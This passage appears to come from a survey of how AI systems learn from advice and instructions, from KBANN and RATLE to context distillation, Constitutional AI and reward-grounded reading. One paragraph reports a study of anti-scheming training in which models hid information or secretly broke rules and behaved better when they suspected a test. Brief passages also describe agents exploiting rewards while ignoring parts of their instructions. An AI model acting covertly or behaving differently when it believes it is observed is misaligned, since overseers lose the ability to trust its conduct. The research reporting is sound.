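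When an explanation fails over a sequence of steps, the robot cannot tell which step it has misunderstood, so it abandons the explanation and guesses the conditions from rules of thumb. The researchers tested this by removing its knowledge that closing a hand around a block means holding the block. It still learned to pick up blocks, but its new rules applied to blocks of any size, including those too big to grasp, and not to other objects. The teacher could correct the rules, but only after noticing the mistakes.

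Huffman and Laird list 11 requirements for a robot that people could teach freely, and by their count Instructo-Soar fully or partly meets seven. A teacher cannot interrupt the program, which can add missing knowledge but cannot correct wrong knowledge. It asks for help only at an impasse, so it will not ask about a method that works but is inefficient. The demonstrations took place in a small simulated room that the robot perceived perfectly, so they show what kinds of instruction the design can handle, but not how well it would work for ordinary teachers.

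### Later interactive task learning

Researchers now use the term interactive task learning when people teach an agent new tasks through conversation while it works. Laird's group went on to build Rosie, a Soar agent that learns games, puzzles and simple robot tasks this way. In the 2020s the group also had such agents query a language model for missing goals and steps, with the teacher approving or rejecting its answers. This reduces the teacher's work, but the teacher must still be able to recognize a bad answer.

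Proceduralization does not explain how a new instruction connects with skills the learner already has. Work on ACT-R, the successor to ACT, addressed this question. *Integration and reuse in cognitive skill acquisition* presents a model that learns from instructions and reuses component skills from one task in another. The model accounts for human behavior in seven kinds of task.

Most language-model agents in use in 2026 skip the compiling step. Claude Code, for example, can keep a user's standing instructions in a text file, which the model reads at the start of each session. This makes the instructions easy to inspect and change. But following an instruction a hundred times does not alter the model's weights, so the agent has to interpret it afresh each time, like a geometry student who still has to reread the postulate.

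## Compiling rules and advice into network weights

A neural network's weights directly determine its behavior, so an instruction stored in them doesn't have to be reread. McCarthy had doubted that anyone could easily store instructions this way, but if-then rules turned out to be an exception. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes KBANN, a program that converts a set of rules into a network by a fixed procedure and then trains the network on examples. Warren McCulloch, Walter Pitts and Stephen Kleene had worked out decades earlier how simple threshold units can represent logical rules. KBANN added the training, which uses examples to correct rules that are only roughly right.

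### From rules to units

KBANN creates an input unit for each fact, an output unit for each final conclusion and a hidden unit for each conclusion in between. A link runs from each condition of a rule to the rule's conclusion. Its weight is w if the condition must be true and −w if the condition must be false. The conclusion's unit adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts a threshold and passes the result through a smooth step called the sigmoid:

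output = 1 / (1 + e^−(sum − threshold))

If all of a rule's conditions must hold (an AND), the threshold is (P − ½)w, where P is the number of conditions that must be true. If any one of several conditions is enough (an OR), the threshold is w/2. When w is 1, these formulas give the thresholds of 1.5 and 0.5 from the earlier example of a unit that detects void opponents. Towell and Shavlik usually set w to 4 because that worked well in practice.

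Under one rule, leading clubs is risky if an opponent is void in clubs and the queen of spades is still out. The rule has two conditions, so its threshold is 1.5 × 4 = 6. When both are true, the sum is 8 and the output is sigmoid(8 − 6) = 0.88. When only one is true, the sum is 4 and the output is sigmoid(4 − 6) = 0.12. The table compares this unit with an OR of two conditions, whose threshold is 2.

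| Conditions true | Output of the AND unit | Output of the OR unit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.002 | 0.12 |
| One | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.998 |

The same rule could instead require that the fact "someone has played the queen" be false. Only one condition must then be true, so the threshold falls to 2, and the link from the new fact has a weight of −4. If an opponent is void and the queen is still out, the result is again 4 − 2 = 2. If an opponent is void but someone has played the queen, it is 4 − 4 − 2 = −2.

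With w at 4, the untrained network only approximates the rules, though Towell and Shavlik describe it as responding exactly as the rules do. An AND unit whose inputs are all 1 outputs 0.88. A unit that receives 0.88 from each of two such units outputs 0.74, and one that receives 0.74 from each of two units outputs 0.48, even though every fact at the bottom of the chain is true. With w at 8, the third output would be about 0.97. A larger weight makes the network follow the rules more closely, but it also pushes the outputs closer to 0 and 1, which makes them harder to change in training.

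### The rest of the algorithm

When several rules lead to the same conclusion, KBANN gives each rule its own AND unit and joins these units with an OR. Suppose one rule requires conditions 1, 2 and 3, and another requires 4, 5, 6 and 7. If all seven conditions fed a single unit, its threshold would have to be low enough for the first three to activate it, but then it would also be activated by 1, 4 and 7, which satisfy neither rule.

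The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Rewrite alternative rules in this way.
2. Create the units and links, and set the weights and thresholds.
3. Number the units by level, which is the length of the longest path from the unit back to an input.
4. Add extra hidden units, if the user asks for them.
5. Add inputs for facts that the rules don't mention but an expert thinks may matter.
6. Link each unit to every unit on the next level, giving the new links a weight of zero.
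7. Add a small random number to every weight and threshold.

The first two steps reproduce the rules, and the others let the network learn things the rules left out. A zero-weight link has no effect at first, but training can strengthen it if the examples show that the linked fact matters. In the Hearts example, KBANN might link "hearts have been played" to the unit for risky leads even though the rule doesn't mention hearts.

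The network then learns by backpropagation, the standard method of working out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusting it. A network built from rules is harder than usual to correct this way, because its outputs start close to 0 or 1 even when they are wrong. Suppose an output is 0.01 and should be 1. With the usual squared error, the correction is proportional to the error times a(1 − a), where a is the output. That is 0.99 × 0.0099, or about 0.01, so the network hardly changes even though its answer is almost completely wrong. Towell and Shavlik instead used cross-entropy, which makes the correction proportional to the error alone. In this case, the correction is about a hundred times larger.

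KBANN accepts only some kinds of advice. Its rules cannot contain variables, so one general statement has to be written as many specific rules. "A player who doesn't follow suit has no cards of that suit" would need 12 rules in a four-player game, one for each suit and opponent, and training could change one without changing the other 11. The rules also cannot depend on their own conclusions. They describe the situation, for example by concluding that a lead is risky, so a person who wants the network to choose an action has to decide how that conclusion should affect the choice.

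### Tests on DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on two problems in molecular biology. In one, the program had to recognize promoters, short stretches of DNA just before a gene where a protein binds to start reading the gene. The dataset contained 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. A colleague, M. Noordewier, had derived 14 rules from the biological literature. According to the rules, a promoter has certain patterns at two contact sites and another pattern that affects the molecule's shape.

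None of the 53 promoters satisfied the rules as written, because the patterns were too strict. For example, one of the alternative patterns for a contact site requires six particular letters in a row, so a sequence with only five of them fails. This requirement is easy to relax in a network. The unit for that pattern has a threshold of 5.5w, and lowering it to 4.5w would let any five of the six letters activate it. Training can make such adjustments and can also give more weight to the letters that matter most.

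The trained KBANN networks made fewer errors on new sequences than any of six methods that learn only from examples. The main comparison was with ordinary neural networks that had one layer of hidden units and random starting weights. With few training examples, KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower. With 80 examples, the gap shrank to about four points. KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within five points of its final error rate, while ordinary networks needed more than 50. KBANN also stayed at least five points ahead of EITHER and Labyrinth-k, two programs that learned from both rules and examples but did not use neural networks.

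KBANN did less well on the other problem, which was to find splice junctions, the places where a cell cuts out unneeded stretches of genetic material before making a protein. The 23 rules classified 61 percent of sequences correctly, mostly by labeling them as having no junction. KBANN was again about 20 points more accurate than the ordinary networks when examples were scarce, but it was two points less accurate with the largest training set.

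Towell and Shavlik suggest two reasons. The splice-junction rules had few intermediate conclusions, so they gave the network little structure to build on. The rules may also have kept the network close to the experts' solution when there was enough data to find a better one. Both reasons may be right, and the second implies that advice useful to a beginner can hold back a learner with plenty of experience.

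Some of the comparisons also depend on how the researchers counted errors. When they compared KBANN with six other methods, they ran each order-sensitive program on 11 orderings of the promoter examples and counted a sequence as wrong only if the program misclassified it in most of them. In that comparison, KBANN did slightly better than ordinary networks on splice junctions with about 900 training examples. With a simple average of errors and the same number of examples, it was 1.2 points behind. KBANN's large advantage with few examples does not depend on how errors are counted.

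Part of KBANN's success came from backpropagation, which was better than the learning methods underlying EITHER and Labyrinth-k. But KBANN also improved on backpropagation by a larger proportion than the other two improved on their underlying methods. To test whether the rules helped through the network's layout or its starting weights, Towell and Shavlik built networks with the same units and links as KBANN's but random weights. They concluded that the rules helped both by picking out the relevant letters and by supplying useful intermediate concepts such as "contact".

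### Advice in the middle of a game

KBANN takes all its rules before training and learns to classify. Advice about what to do often comes later, when an advisor sees a learner make a mistake. *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1994) extended the method to Q-learning, using a neural network that takes a description of the situation and outputs a Q-value for each action. The system, RATLE, can add new units to that network at any point in training.

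The advisor writes in a small programming language with if-then statements and loops. Nandivada reproduces an example from a video game in which an agent avoids enemies on a grid. If an enemy is near and to the west, and an obstacle is near and to the north, the agent should move east and then north.

"Near" has no exact boundary, so RATLE treats it as a fuzzy term, which can be true to a degree. The agent senses the area around it as a set of sectors, and each input to the network is the percentage of a sector that some type of object occupies. Someone has to define "near" in terms of these inputs in advance, and that definition applies whenever any advisor uses the word. A unit for "an enemy is near and to the west" can then become more active as enemies fill more of the close western sectors.

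RATLE carries out the two-step plan as follows:

1. A new hidden unit, A, becomes active when the enemy and the obstacle are both in the stated positions. It raises the Q-value of moving east.
2. At the next step, the network receives two additional inputs. One records whether A was active a moment ago, and the other records whether the agent has just moved east.
3. Another new unit, B, becomes active if both are true. It raises the Q-value of moving north.

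Without the memory in the second step, the agent would lose the plan as soon as it moved, because it would no longer be where the advice applied. If it takes any action other than moving east, B stays off and the plan ends.

Loops also use memory units. Another piece of advice in Nandivada's slides is for an agent that is surrounded, with an enemy near and something it can safely push to the east. The agent should push east, move east, and repeat both steps until it can no longer push or is no longer surrounded. The memory units keep track of which half of the loop the agent is in. An advisor can also define a term such as "surrounded" and use it in later advice.

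The new units change the agent's Q-value estimates but do not dictate its actions. Suppose the network gives a Q-value of 1.1 to standing still and 0.8 to moving east. If unit A raises the value of moving east by 0.5, to 1.3, the agent moves east. If the network had instead learned a value of 2.0 for standing still, the agent would stand still despite the advice. Later experience can adjust the inserted weights along with all the others.

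This arrangement lets the advisor be wrong, but it also turns the advisor's recommendation into a prediction, stored by RATLE, that the action will earn more reward. Someone has to choose how much more, because advice like "move east" doesn't include a number. The voting program for Hearts had a similar problem, since FOO's output did not indicate how much any piece of advice should count.

### What the advice did for the agent

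In the game, the agent collects rewards, avoids enemies and can push obstacles at them. According to Gustafson's *Paper Review #5* (2000), which discusses the 1994 experiments, the agent plays on a 7 × 7 grid until an enemy captures it or it has taken 500 steps. It can move or push in any of four directions, or do nothing.

Maclin and Shavlik trained agents for 1,000 games, gave each agent one of four sets of advice, and then trained them for 2,000 more games. Agents in the comparison group trained for all 3,000 games without advice. The table gives the results on test games as Nandivada reports them. The first column of figures is the average total reward, which the agents were learning to maximize.

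| Advice | Total reward | Enemies eliminated | Rewards collected | Actions survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| SimpleMoves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| NonLocalMoves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| ElimEnemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| Surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

All four sets of advice raised the total reward, by 30 to 52 percent. The other columns better show whether the advice kept its meaning. Agents advised on eliminating enemies eliminated almost three times as many as agents without advice, and more than any other group. Agents advised on what to do when surrounded survived longest. The extra learning capacity from the new units would not by itself explain why each set of advice had the largest effect on its own subject.

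The agents were still poor players. Even the longest-lived group survived for about 46 actions out of a possible 500, and Gustafson describes the improvements as minor. That seems harsh for a 52 percent gain, but fair given the level of play. Gustafson also doubts that advice reduces the amount of training an agent needs, since additional units mean additional weights to adjust. The experiment does not settle this because both groups trained for 3,000 games. Advised agents were better after the same amount of training, but the experiment did not measure how many games, if any, the advice saved.

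The agents converged to about the same reward whether they received advice at the start, after 1,000 games or after 2,000 games. This is encouraging for an advisor who prefers to watch first, because the network could still learn from advice after its behavior was established.

In 1996 Maclin and Shavlik added two experiments. The first showed that agents that had already received advice could improve again when they received more, which matters because people seldom think of everything at once. The second showed that inserting advice into the network worked better than a naive technique for using it, so the benefit is less likely to have come from the advice alone.

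RATLE's advisors still had to learn a programming language, and someone had to write a translator for each new game's vocabulary. RATLE could not have used the advice "Run away if you're in trouble" until someone defined "run away" and "trouble" in terms of sectors and moves.

### Soccer advice in English

Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004), in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, wanted to let people write advice in ordinary English. They split the problem into two parts, translating English into a formal language and using the formal advice in a learner.

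For the translation, they used CLANG, a language for coaching teams in the RoboCup simulated soccer competition. They wrote English versions of 500 CLANG statements that competitors had produced in 2003, and a program called SILT learned rules for converting English phrases into CLANG. Given "If player 2 has the ball, player 2 should pass to player 10", such rules first replace "player 2 has the ball" with a formal condition, then "pass to player 10" with a formal action. They then combine the action with the player who should take it, and join the condition and instruction into a complete CLANG rule.

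SILT translated about a third of unseen sentences completely correctly and most of the others mostly correctly. A mostly correct translation may not be good enough for advice, because CLANG marks a recommendation with "do" and a prohibition with "dont". An error in that one word would turn "No one pass to the goalie" into an instruction to pass to the goalie.

The learner played a smaller game called keepaway, in which three keepers try to keep the ball from two takers in a square 20 meters wide. The keeper with the ball can hold it or pass to either teammate. The learner receives a constant reward for every moment the keepers stay in possession, so the value it assigns to each action is an estimate of how long they will keep the ball.

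Kuhlmann and colleagues put advice in a separate unit instead of inserting it among the learned weights. When a rule's conditions hold, the unit adds 2.0 to the value of an action the rule recommends, or subtracts 2.0 from one it advises against. The learner chooses actions based on these adjusted values. It cannot change the advice, but it can learn to cancel it. For example, if a rule recommends holding the ball in a situation where holding works badly, the learner can lower its own estimate for holding by 2.0 or more.

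The separation lets an advisor mention regions and positions that the learner cannot represent. The learner describes the game using 13 distances and angles, while CLANG rules can refer to anything on the field.

The researchers thought of four pieces of advice after watching the players train:

- Hold the ball if no opponent is within 8 meters.
- Pass to a teammate in a different quarter of the field if there are no opponents in that quarter.
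- Pass to a teammate if no opponent is in the triangular lane leading to them.
- Don't pass to a teammate if both players are in the same strip along the edge of the field.

They ran five trials with each piece of advice and compared them with five trials without any. The advice to hold the ball and the advice about quarters clearly helped, and the advice about lanes helped somewhat less. The advice about edges made no consistent difference. Where advice helped, the keepers reached a higher level but, to the researchers' surprise, did not learn faster.

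Combining pieces of advice usually gave worse results than using one, though still better than no advice. Kuhlmann and colleagues suspected that conflicting pieces were canceling each other out. Suppose a keeper's own values are 9.0 for holding and 10.5 for passing. The advice to hold raises 9.0 to 11.0, so the keeper holds. If the advice about lanes also applies, passing rises to 12.5, and the keeper passes, as it would have without advice. A fixed bonus provides no way to specify that one piece of advice should take priority over another.

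The researchers also gave the keepers a full view, instead of the 90-degree cone that simulated players usually see, so that the advice unit could always check whether its conditions held. With normal vision, a keeper could not have verified that no opponent was within 8 meters, and the advice would have had the same kind of data gap as advice about void suits.

The learner received its four pieces of advice in CLANG, not English, so no experiment tested the complete path from a person's sentence to a change in play. The original idea was that keepers should not pass when the takers are too far away to be a threat. The researchers also did part of the operationalizing themselves by setting that distance at 8 meters.

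### Training a model to act as if it had read the instruction

An instruction in a language model's prompt, the text the model reads before it answers, affects the model only while it is in the prompt. Context distillation moves the instruction's effect into the weights by training the model to behave without the instruction as it does with it. Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic described the method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021).

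Let C be the instruction and X some other text, such as a reply. The original model gives X the probability p₀(X | C) when it has read C. The model in training, with weights θ, gives it the probability pθ(X) without reading C. Training adjusts θ to minimize

D( p₀(X | C) ‖ pθ(X) )

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero only when the two are the same.

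Suppose a model is helping someone play Hearts and can recommend leading a club or a diamond. With the advice about void suits in its prompt, it recommends the diamond with probability 0.9 and the club with probability 0.1. Without the advice, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. The KL divergence between these distributions is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.6), or about 0.55. Training reduces it by making the model more likely to recommend the diamond without the advice, until its recommendations are roughly the same as with it.

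Askell and colleagues distilled a prompt of about 4,600 words into a model's weights. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. On their tests of those qualities, the distilled model did about as well as the original model did with the prompt. Removing the prompt also left more room for other text, because the model can read only a limited amount at once.

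In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), Charlie Snell, Dan Klein and Ruiqi Zhong applied the idea to task instructions and written reasoning. Their model first answered questions with instructions in its prompt, writing out its reasoning. They then trained it to produce the same final answers from the questions alone. This training could teach the model new instructions and overwrite old ones. The model also learned to add eight-digit numbers without writing out the steps. ACT's proceduralization is supposed to do something similar for a geometry student, although here the researchers choose what to compile and when.

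The model learns its own earlier interpretation of the instruction. If the prompted model misunderstands the advice about void suits in one case out of ten, training will teach it to repeat those mistakes. If none of the training texts involves a hand in which an opponent is void, the model will behave the same with or without the advice on every example, and the advice will have little effect on the weights. KBANN, by contrast, would have built the unit for the rule even if no example needed it.

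### Weights from a description

Context distillation requires a round of training for each new instruction. A more recent approach trains a second network to produce the change in weights directly from text.

This is feasible because the change can be small. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a large table of weights, W, unchanged and trains two much smaller tables, B and A, whose product is added to W to give W + BA. A set of these smaller tables is called an adapter. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4 percent as many.

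Rujikorn Charakorn and colleagues at Sakana AI built *Text-to-LoRA* (2025), a network that reads a short description of a task and outputs an adapter for it in one pass. They trained the network on 479 language tasks, each with several descriptions, adjusting it until its adapters made a language model better at the tasks. They then gave it descriptions of benchmarks it had not trained on, such as tests of math word problems and scientific reasoning.

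On these new tasks, the generated adapters did better on average than a single adapter trained on all the training tasks together, but they did not match adapters trained on examples from each benchmark. Descriptions that did not fit the task led to worse results, so the content of the descriptions affected the generated weights.

These scores measure skill at a kind of task, not obedience to instructions. A description of mathematical word problems indicates to the network which abilities the language model will need, but it does not require anything the model might otherwise fail to do, such as showing its working or refusing to guess. An adapter could raise a benchmark score while ignoring a condition in the description, and the average score would hardly reveal the failure.

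A successor from the same company, *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), comes closer to compiling advice because it is designed to preserve the content of a particular text. It trains a network to do context distillation in a single pass. The network reads a document and outputs an adapter, with which the language model should then answer questions as if the document were in its prompt. In one test, the adapted model almost always retrieved a piece of information hidden in a long text, even when the text was more than four times as long as the model could normally read. Retrieving a fact is an easier test than following advice, which also requires recognizing when the advice applies.

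### Training on written principles

AI companies use related methods to put general principles into their models. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic started from 16 short principles, most of them about avoiding harmful answers. The model replied to provocative requests, criticized each reply against one of the principles and rewrote it. The researchers trained the model on the rewritten replies. They then had a model choose which of two replies better fit a principle, and based the reward for reinforcement learning on these choices.

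In the main evaluation, people talked with the models and chose between their replies. They judged the resulting model less harmful than models trained on human judgments of harm, at a similar level of helpfulness. Its training used no human labels identifying harmful replies, so the principles replaced many thousands of individual human ratings that would otherwise have been needed.

OpenAI's version, which Melody Guan and colleagues described in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), trains a model in two stages to recall written rules and reason about them before it answers. In the first stage, a model receives a request with the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy and writes out its reasoning and an answer. Another model, which also has the policy, discards poor results. The researchers then remove the policy from the prompts and train on the remaining examples, so the model learns to recall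 the policy without being given it. In the second stage, the model goes through reinforcement learning with rewards from a judge that has access to the policy.

The researchers measured both kinds of mistake. Their o1 model was better than GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, at resisting prompts designed to get around its rules, and it also refused fewer harmless requests. Improving on both is important because a model can easily avoid one kind of mistake by making more of the other.

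Bronson Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI later used the same method to teach models not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from a user or secretly breaking a rule. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), they report that the o3 model's rate of covert actions across 26 tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. Most of the tests differed from the training situations, so the model had not simply memorized what to do in each. But after training, the model mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be taking a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

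In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer document to replace its short list of principles. Apart from a few absolute prohibitions, the new constitution mostly explains how Claude should weigh different considerations and why. Claude uses it to produce training material, including conversations in which the constitution is relevant, suitable replies, and rankings of possible replies. Anthropic expects a model that understands the purpose of a principle to apply it better in unforeseen situations. Instructo-Soar's robot likewise learned more from the ban on grasping green blocks once it had the reason for the ban.

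With all of these methods, researchers have to test a model's behavior to find out what it has absorbed. In an untrained KBANN network, a person can find the unit that represents a rule, read the rule's conditions from the links and delete the unit to remove the rule. A sentence in Anthropic's constitution has no such unit, and it affects the weights only through the examples and rewards that a model produced after reading it. Those effects are mixed with the effects of every other sentence and the rest of the training. To withdraw the sentence, Anthropic would have to edit the document, generate new examples and rewards, and retrain the model.

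## Learning what instructions mean from task reward

KBANN and RATLE needed advice in a formal language, and SILT learned to translate English into one from examples that people had translated. A learner doesn't need these translations if it can act on an instruction and receive a reward based on how well it did. It tries one interpretation, and the reward makes it more or less likely to interpret similar words the same way again.

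### Windows help articles

*Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions* (Branavan, Chen and colleagues, 2009) used this method to carry out the instructions in Windows help articles, such as one on removing a temporary folder. At each step, the program picked some words from the current sentence, a command such as left-click or type, and an object on the screen. It had about 27 choices per step, and an article took about ten steps. The wording also varied, with at least six ways of telling users to click "internet options" on the "tools" menu.

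The program's policy gives each possible action a probability:

p(a | s; θ) = e^(θ · φ(s, a)) / Σ e^(θ · φ(s, a′))

Here s is the situation, which includes the screen, the article and the words the program has already used. φ(s, a) is a list of 4,438 features of taking action a in that situation, and θ holds a weight for each feature. One feature might be 1 if the chosen words include "select" and the command is a left-click, and 0 otherwise. Another measures how closely a word resembles the label on the chosen object. Actions whose features have high weights are more probable. The sum runs over all the available actions a′.

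The program works through an article, choosing actions according to these probabilities, and receives a reward r for the attempt. It then changes the weights:

θ ← θ + r Σ [ φ(s, a) − average φ(s, a′) ]

For each step of the attempt, this sum compares the features of the action the program took with the average features of all the actions it could have taken, weighted by their probabilities. A positive reward moves the weights toward the features of the actions it took, and a negative reward moves them away.

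Suppose the program reads "select" and is equally likely to left-click or double-click. The feature that pairs "select" with left-clicking is 1 if the program left-clicks and 0 if it double-clicks, so its average is 0.5. If the program left-clicks and receives a reward of 1, the feature's weight rises by 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. If this were the only feature, the probability of left-clicking would rise from 50 to 62 percent. A reward of −1 would instead lower it to 38 percent, so the program can learn from rewards what "select" means without being told.

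Branavan and colleagues rewarded their program based on whether it could continue, because checking automatically whether it had fixed the user's problem was too hard. If no word in the next sentence resembled anything on the screen, the program had probably made a mistake earlier, and it received −1. Otherwise it received a positive reward, which was larger if it had used more of the words and taken fewer actions. A wrong click could still be rewarded if it opened a window that happened to contain a matching label. The check works because each step in a help article prepares for the next, so it doesn't suit advice such as "avoid taking points", which has no next step.

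The researchers also tested the method on Crossblock, a puzzle in which the player clears a grid by drawing lines through a set number of squares. Written tutorials describe the solutions, and the program can easily check whether it has cleared the grid. The table shows results on new articles and puzzles.

| Training | Windows actions correct | Windows articles correct | Puzzles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
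| Reward only | 64.7% | 37.5% | 45.3% |
| Reward, plus correct actions for about a quarter of the texts | 72.3% | 47.5% | 52.3% |
| Correct actions for every text | 75.6% | 52.5% | 63.0% |

A simple program that left-clicked on whatever the article named got 28.7 percent of the Windows actions right, so the learner learned a good deal from the reward. But a version that could not read the tutorials still solved 34 percent of the puzzles. Every puzzle has the same goal, so a learner can earn rewards by getting better at puzzles without getting better at reading.

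### The Civilization manual

Help articles spell out every action, but a strategy manual is closer to advice because the player must decide when each suggestion applies. *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2014) describes a program, first presented in 2011, that plays the strategy game Civilization II while reading its official manual. Players build cities, develop technologies and fight wars. The manual recommends, for example, building cities on plains or grassland beside a river.

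A player controls about 18 units, each with about 15 possible actions, which gives roughly 10^21 combinations per turn. The program simplifies this by choosing each unit's action separately. Before each turn, it runs a Monte Carlo search, simulating 500 games of 20 steps each from the current position to estimate how good each action is. The reward is the ratio of the program's score to the opponent's.

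The manual affects these simulations through the Q-values, in three stages:

1. The program chooses one of the manual's 2,083 sentences. The probability of a sentence is proportional to e^(u · φ), where φ describes how the sentence relates to the game and the action under consideration, and u is a set of weights.
2. It labels each word of the sentence as describing an action, describing the state of the game, or neither. A second set of weights, v, determines the labels.
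3. It calculates Q = w · f, where f combines facts about the game and the action with the labeled words, and w is a third set of weights.

Suppose some settlers are near a city, and the program has chosen a sentence about settlers irrigating land. One feature in f is 1 if the action is "irrigate" and the sentence has "irrigate" as an action word. If simulated games in which the settlers irrigate end with good scores, the weight of that feature rises. The correction is similar to the one in Q-learning:

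θ ← θ + α [ R − Q(s, a) ] ∇Q(s, a)

R is the result of the simulated game, and ∇Q shows how much each weight affected the estimate. The same error adjusts all three sets of weights, so the program uses only the results of its games to learn which sentences are relevant and which words describe actions. It did have some help with the language, because a separate program analyzed the grammar of each sentence and some words in the manual matched the names of things in the game.

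The program relearns all its weights from zero on every turn, so what it learns about "irrigate" on turn 10 is gone by turn 11. Carrying the weights over didn't help, possibly because the game changes so much as players acquire new technologies.

### Whether the manual mattered

The researchers played each version 200 times against the game's built-in opponent and counted wins within 100 steps.

| Version | Games won |
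|---|---|
| No manual, simple Q-values | 17.3% |
| No manual, larger neural network | 26.1% |
| Manual with its words scrambled | 40.3% |
| Manual, random word labels | 44% |
| Manual, no word labels | 46.7% |
| Manual, full program | 53.7% |

The program won 65.4 percent of full-length games with the manual, while the better of the two versions without it won 31.5 percent. The full-game results published in 2011 were too high for all versions because the game software crashed more often when the program was losing.

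The scrambled manual is the most informative control. It has the same words as the real manual, in random order, and the program that uses it has a network of the same size. This version's win rate was 14 points higher than that of the best version without text, which is about half of the full program's advantage. The words themselves may have contributed to this gain, because the scrambled manual still contains "river" and "irrigate", and the program could match them to the game. Branavan and colleagues instead treat this version as having no information from the text, which would mean that the larger network accounts for the 14 points. Only the remaining 13 points clearly depend on what the sentences mean.

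The program's reading was useful but not very accurate. Its labels matched a person's for 45.1 percent of words, while random labeling would get a third right. In another test, the researchers mixed the manual with an equal number of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The program chose sentences from the manual 71.8 percent of the time overall, but 94.2 percent in the first 25 steps. The manual is for beginners and mostly covers the opening. A version that stopped reading after 50 steps won just as often as one that read throughout.

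The reward also determined which parts of the manual the program used, because it learned only from advice that improved its score. All versions learned to build an army and attack early, since that was the fastest way to raise the score against this opponent. Civilization can also be won by sending a spaceship to another world, but a program that looks only 20 steps ahead would gain little from advice about that. A player who wanted the program to win peacefully would have had to change the reward.

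### Games that require reading

A program can learn to play Civilization without a manual, so it is hard to measure how much reading helps. Later researchers built games whose rules change every time. *RTFM* (Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019) gives a program a page of rules and a goal, such as defeating the Order of the Forest. The program has to learn from the page that goblins belong to that order and that "fanatical" weapons beat fire monsters, then pick up the fanatical sword and attack the fire goblin. In the next game, goblins may belong to another team, and beating them may take a different weapon.

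On the simplest version, the program won 83 percent of games with new rules. On the full version, with a larger grid, moving monsters and more varied language, it won 43 percent, while people could win consistently. Some weaker programs learned to attack the right monster with a random weapon. This wins about half the time, which earned them enough reward to keep ignoring the half of the instructions about weapons.

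RTFM uses the same names in the text and in the game. *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, 2021) introduced Messenger, a game that removes this help. The player must collect a message and take it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. The manual may describe a mage as the enemy, but the player sees only symbols and has to learn from rewards which one is the mage.

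The program EMMA compares each symbol with each sentence and turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. If a symbol's scores with three sentences are 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. EMMA then replaces the symbol with a mixture of the sentences' contents in those proportions. The part of the network that chooses moves therefore receives something like "enemy" instead of "mage", and can use the same policy whatever the enemy is. When a move earns a reward, training strengthens the matches that led to it.

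| Percentage of new games won | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA | 85 | 85 | 10 |
| Program told which sentence describes which symbol | 97 | 87 | 80 |
| Expert human players | 98 | 98 | 84 |

In the third stage, two mages may look the same, and the manual distinguishes them by their movement, with one chasing the player and the other fleeing. EMMA could learn the meaning of names from rewards, but not of descriptions of movement. When some descriptions stated what an entity was not, its win rate on new games in the second stage fell to 59 percent, with large differences between training runs. This trouble with negation is a serious weakness for following advice, because much advice tells people what not to do.

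EMMA got some of its knowledge of language from BERT, an earlier language model it used to represent the sentences, rather than from rewards. BERT had already learned from other text that "mage" and "wizard" are similar, which probably helps explain why EMMA won 75 percent of games that used synonyms absent from its training.

Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, addressed the problem with movement. To match entities to sentences, their program uses a number for each entity that is 1 if it is moving directly away from the player and −1 if it is moving directly toward the player. The program also learns to predict what will happen next in the game and trains its policy on those predictions. Nguyen and Lee report that it handled new games better than earlier systems in several settings. The improvement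 came partly from the movement measure, which the researchers supplied and EMMA would have had to learn.

### Language models as readers

Language models have already learned most of the vocabulary, so an agent no longer has to learn it from rewards. *Read and Reap the Rewards* (2023) uses a language model to answer questions about the official manual of an Atari video game. Its system uses the answers to decide which events in the game are good or bad, and gives an ordinary reinforcement learner extra rewards or penalties when they occur. The manual affects the learner only through these rewards and penalties.

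*SPRING* (2023) describes a system that involves no training. It gives GPT-4 the text of the research paper that introduced Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements, and has the model play. The system scored 27.3 percent. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) reports a score of 3.4 percent for GPT-4 alone. But that paper's own system, which learns from rewards, overtook SPRING after five million training steps.

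SPRING's result may not be due entirely to the Crafter paper. SPRING also has its own procedure for reasoning about the game, and GPT-4 could already answer many questions about Crafter, getting 81 percent of 72 multiple-choice questions right in *Mars* (2024). *SmartPlay* (2023) points out that the Crafter paper leaves out facts a player needs, such as how many stones it takes to make a furnace. *Mars* also changed the game's rules to contradict common sense, and giving a model the ordinary rules then made it play worse in one type of world.

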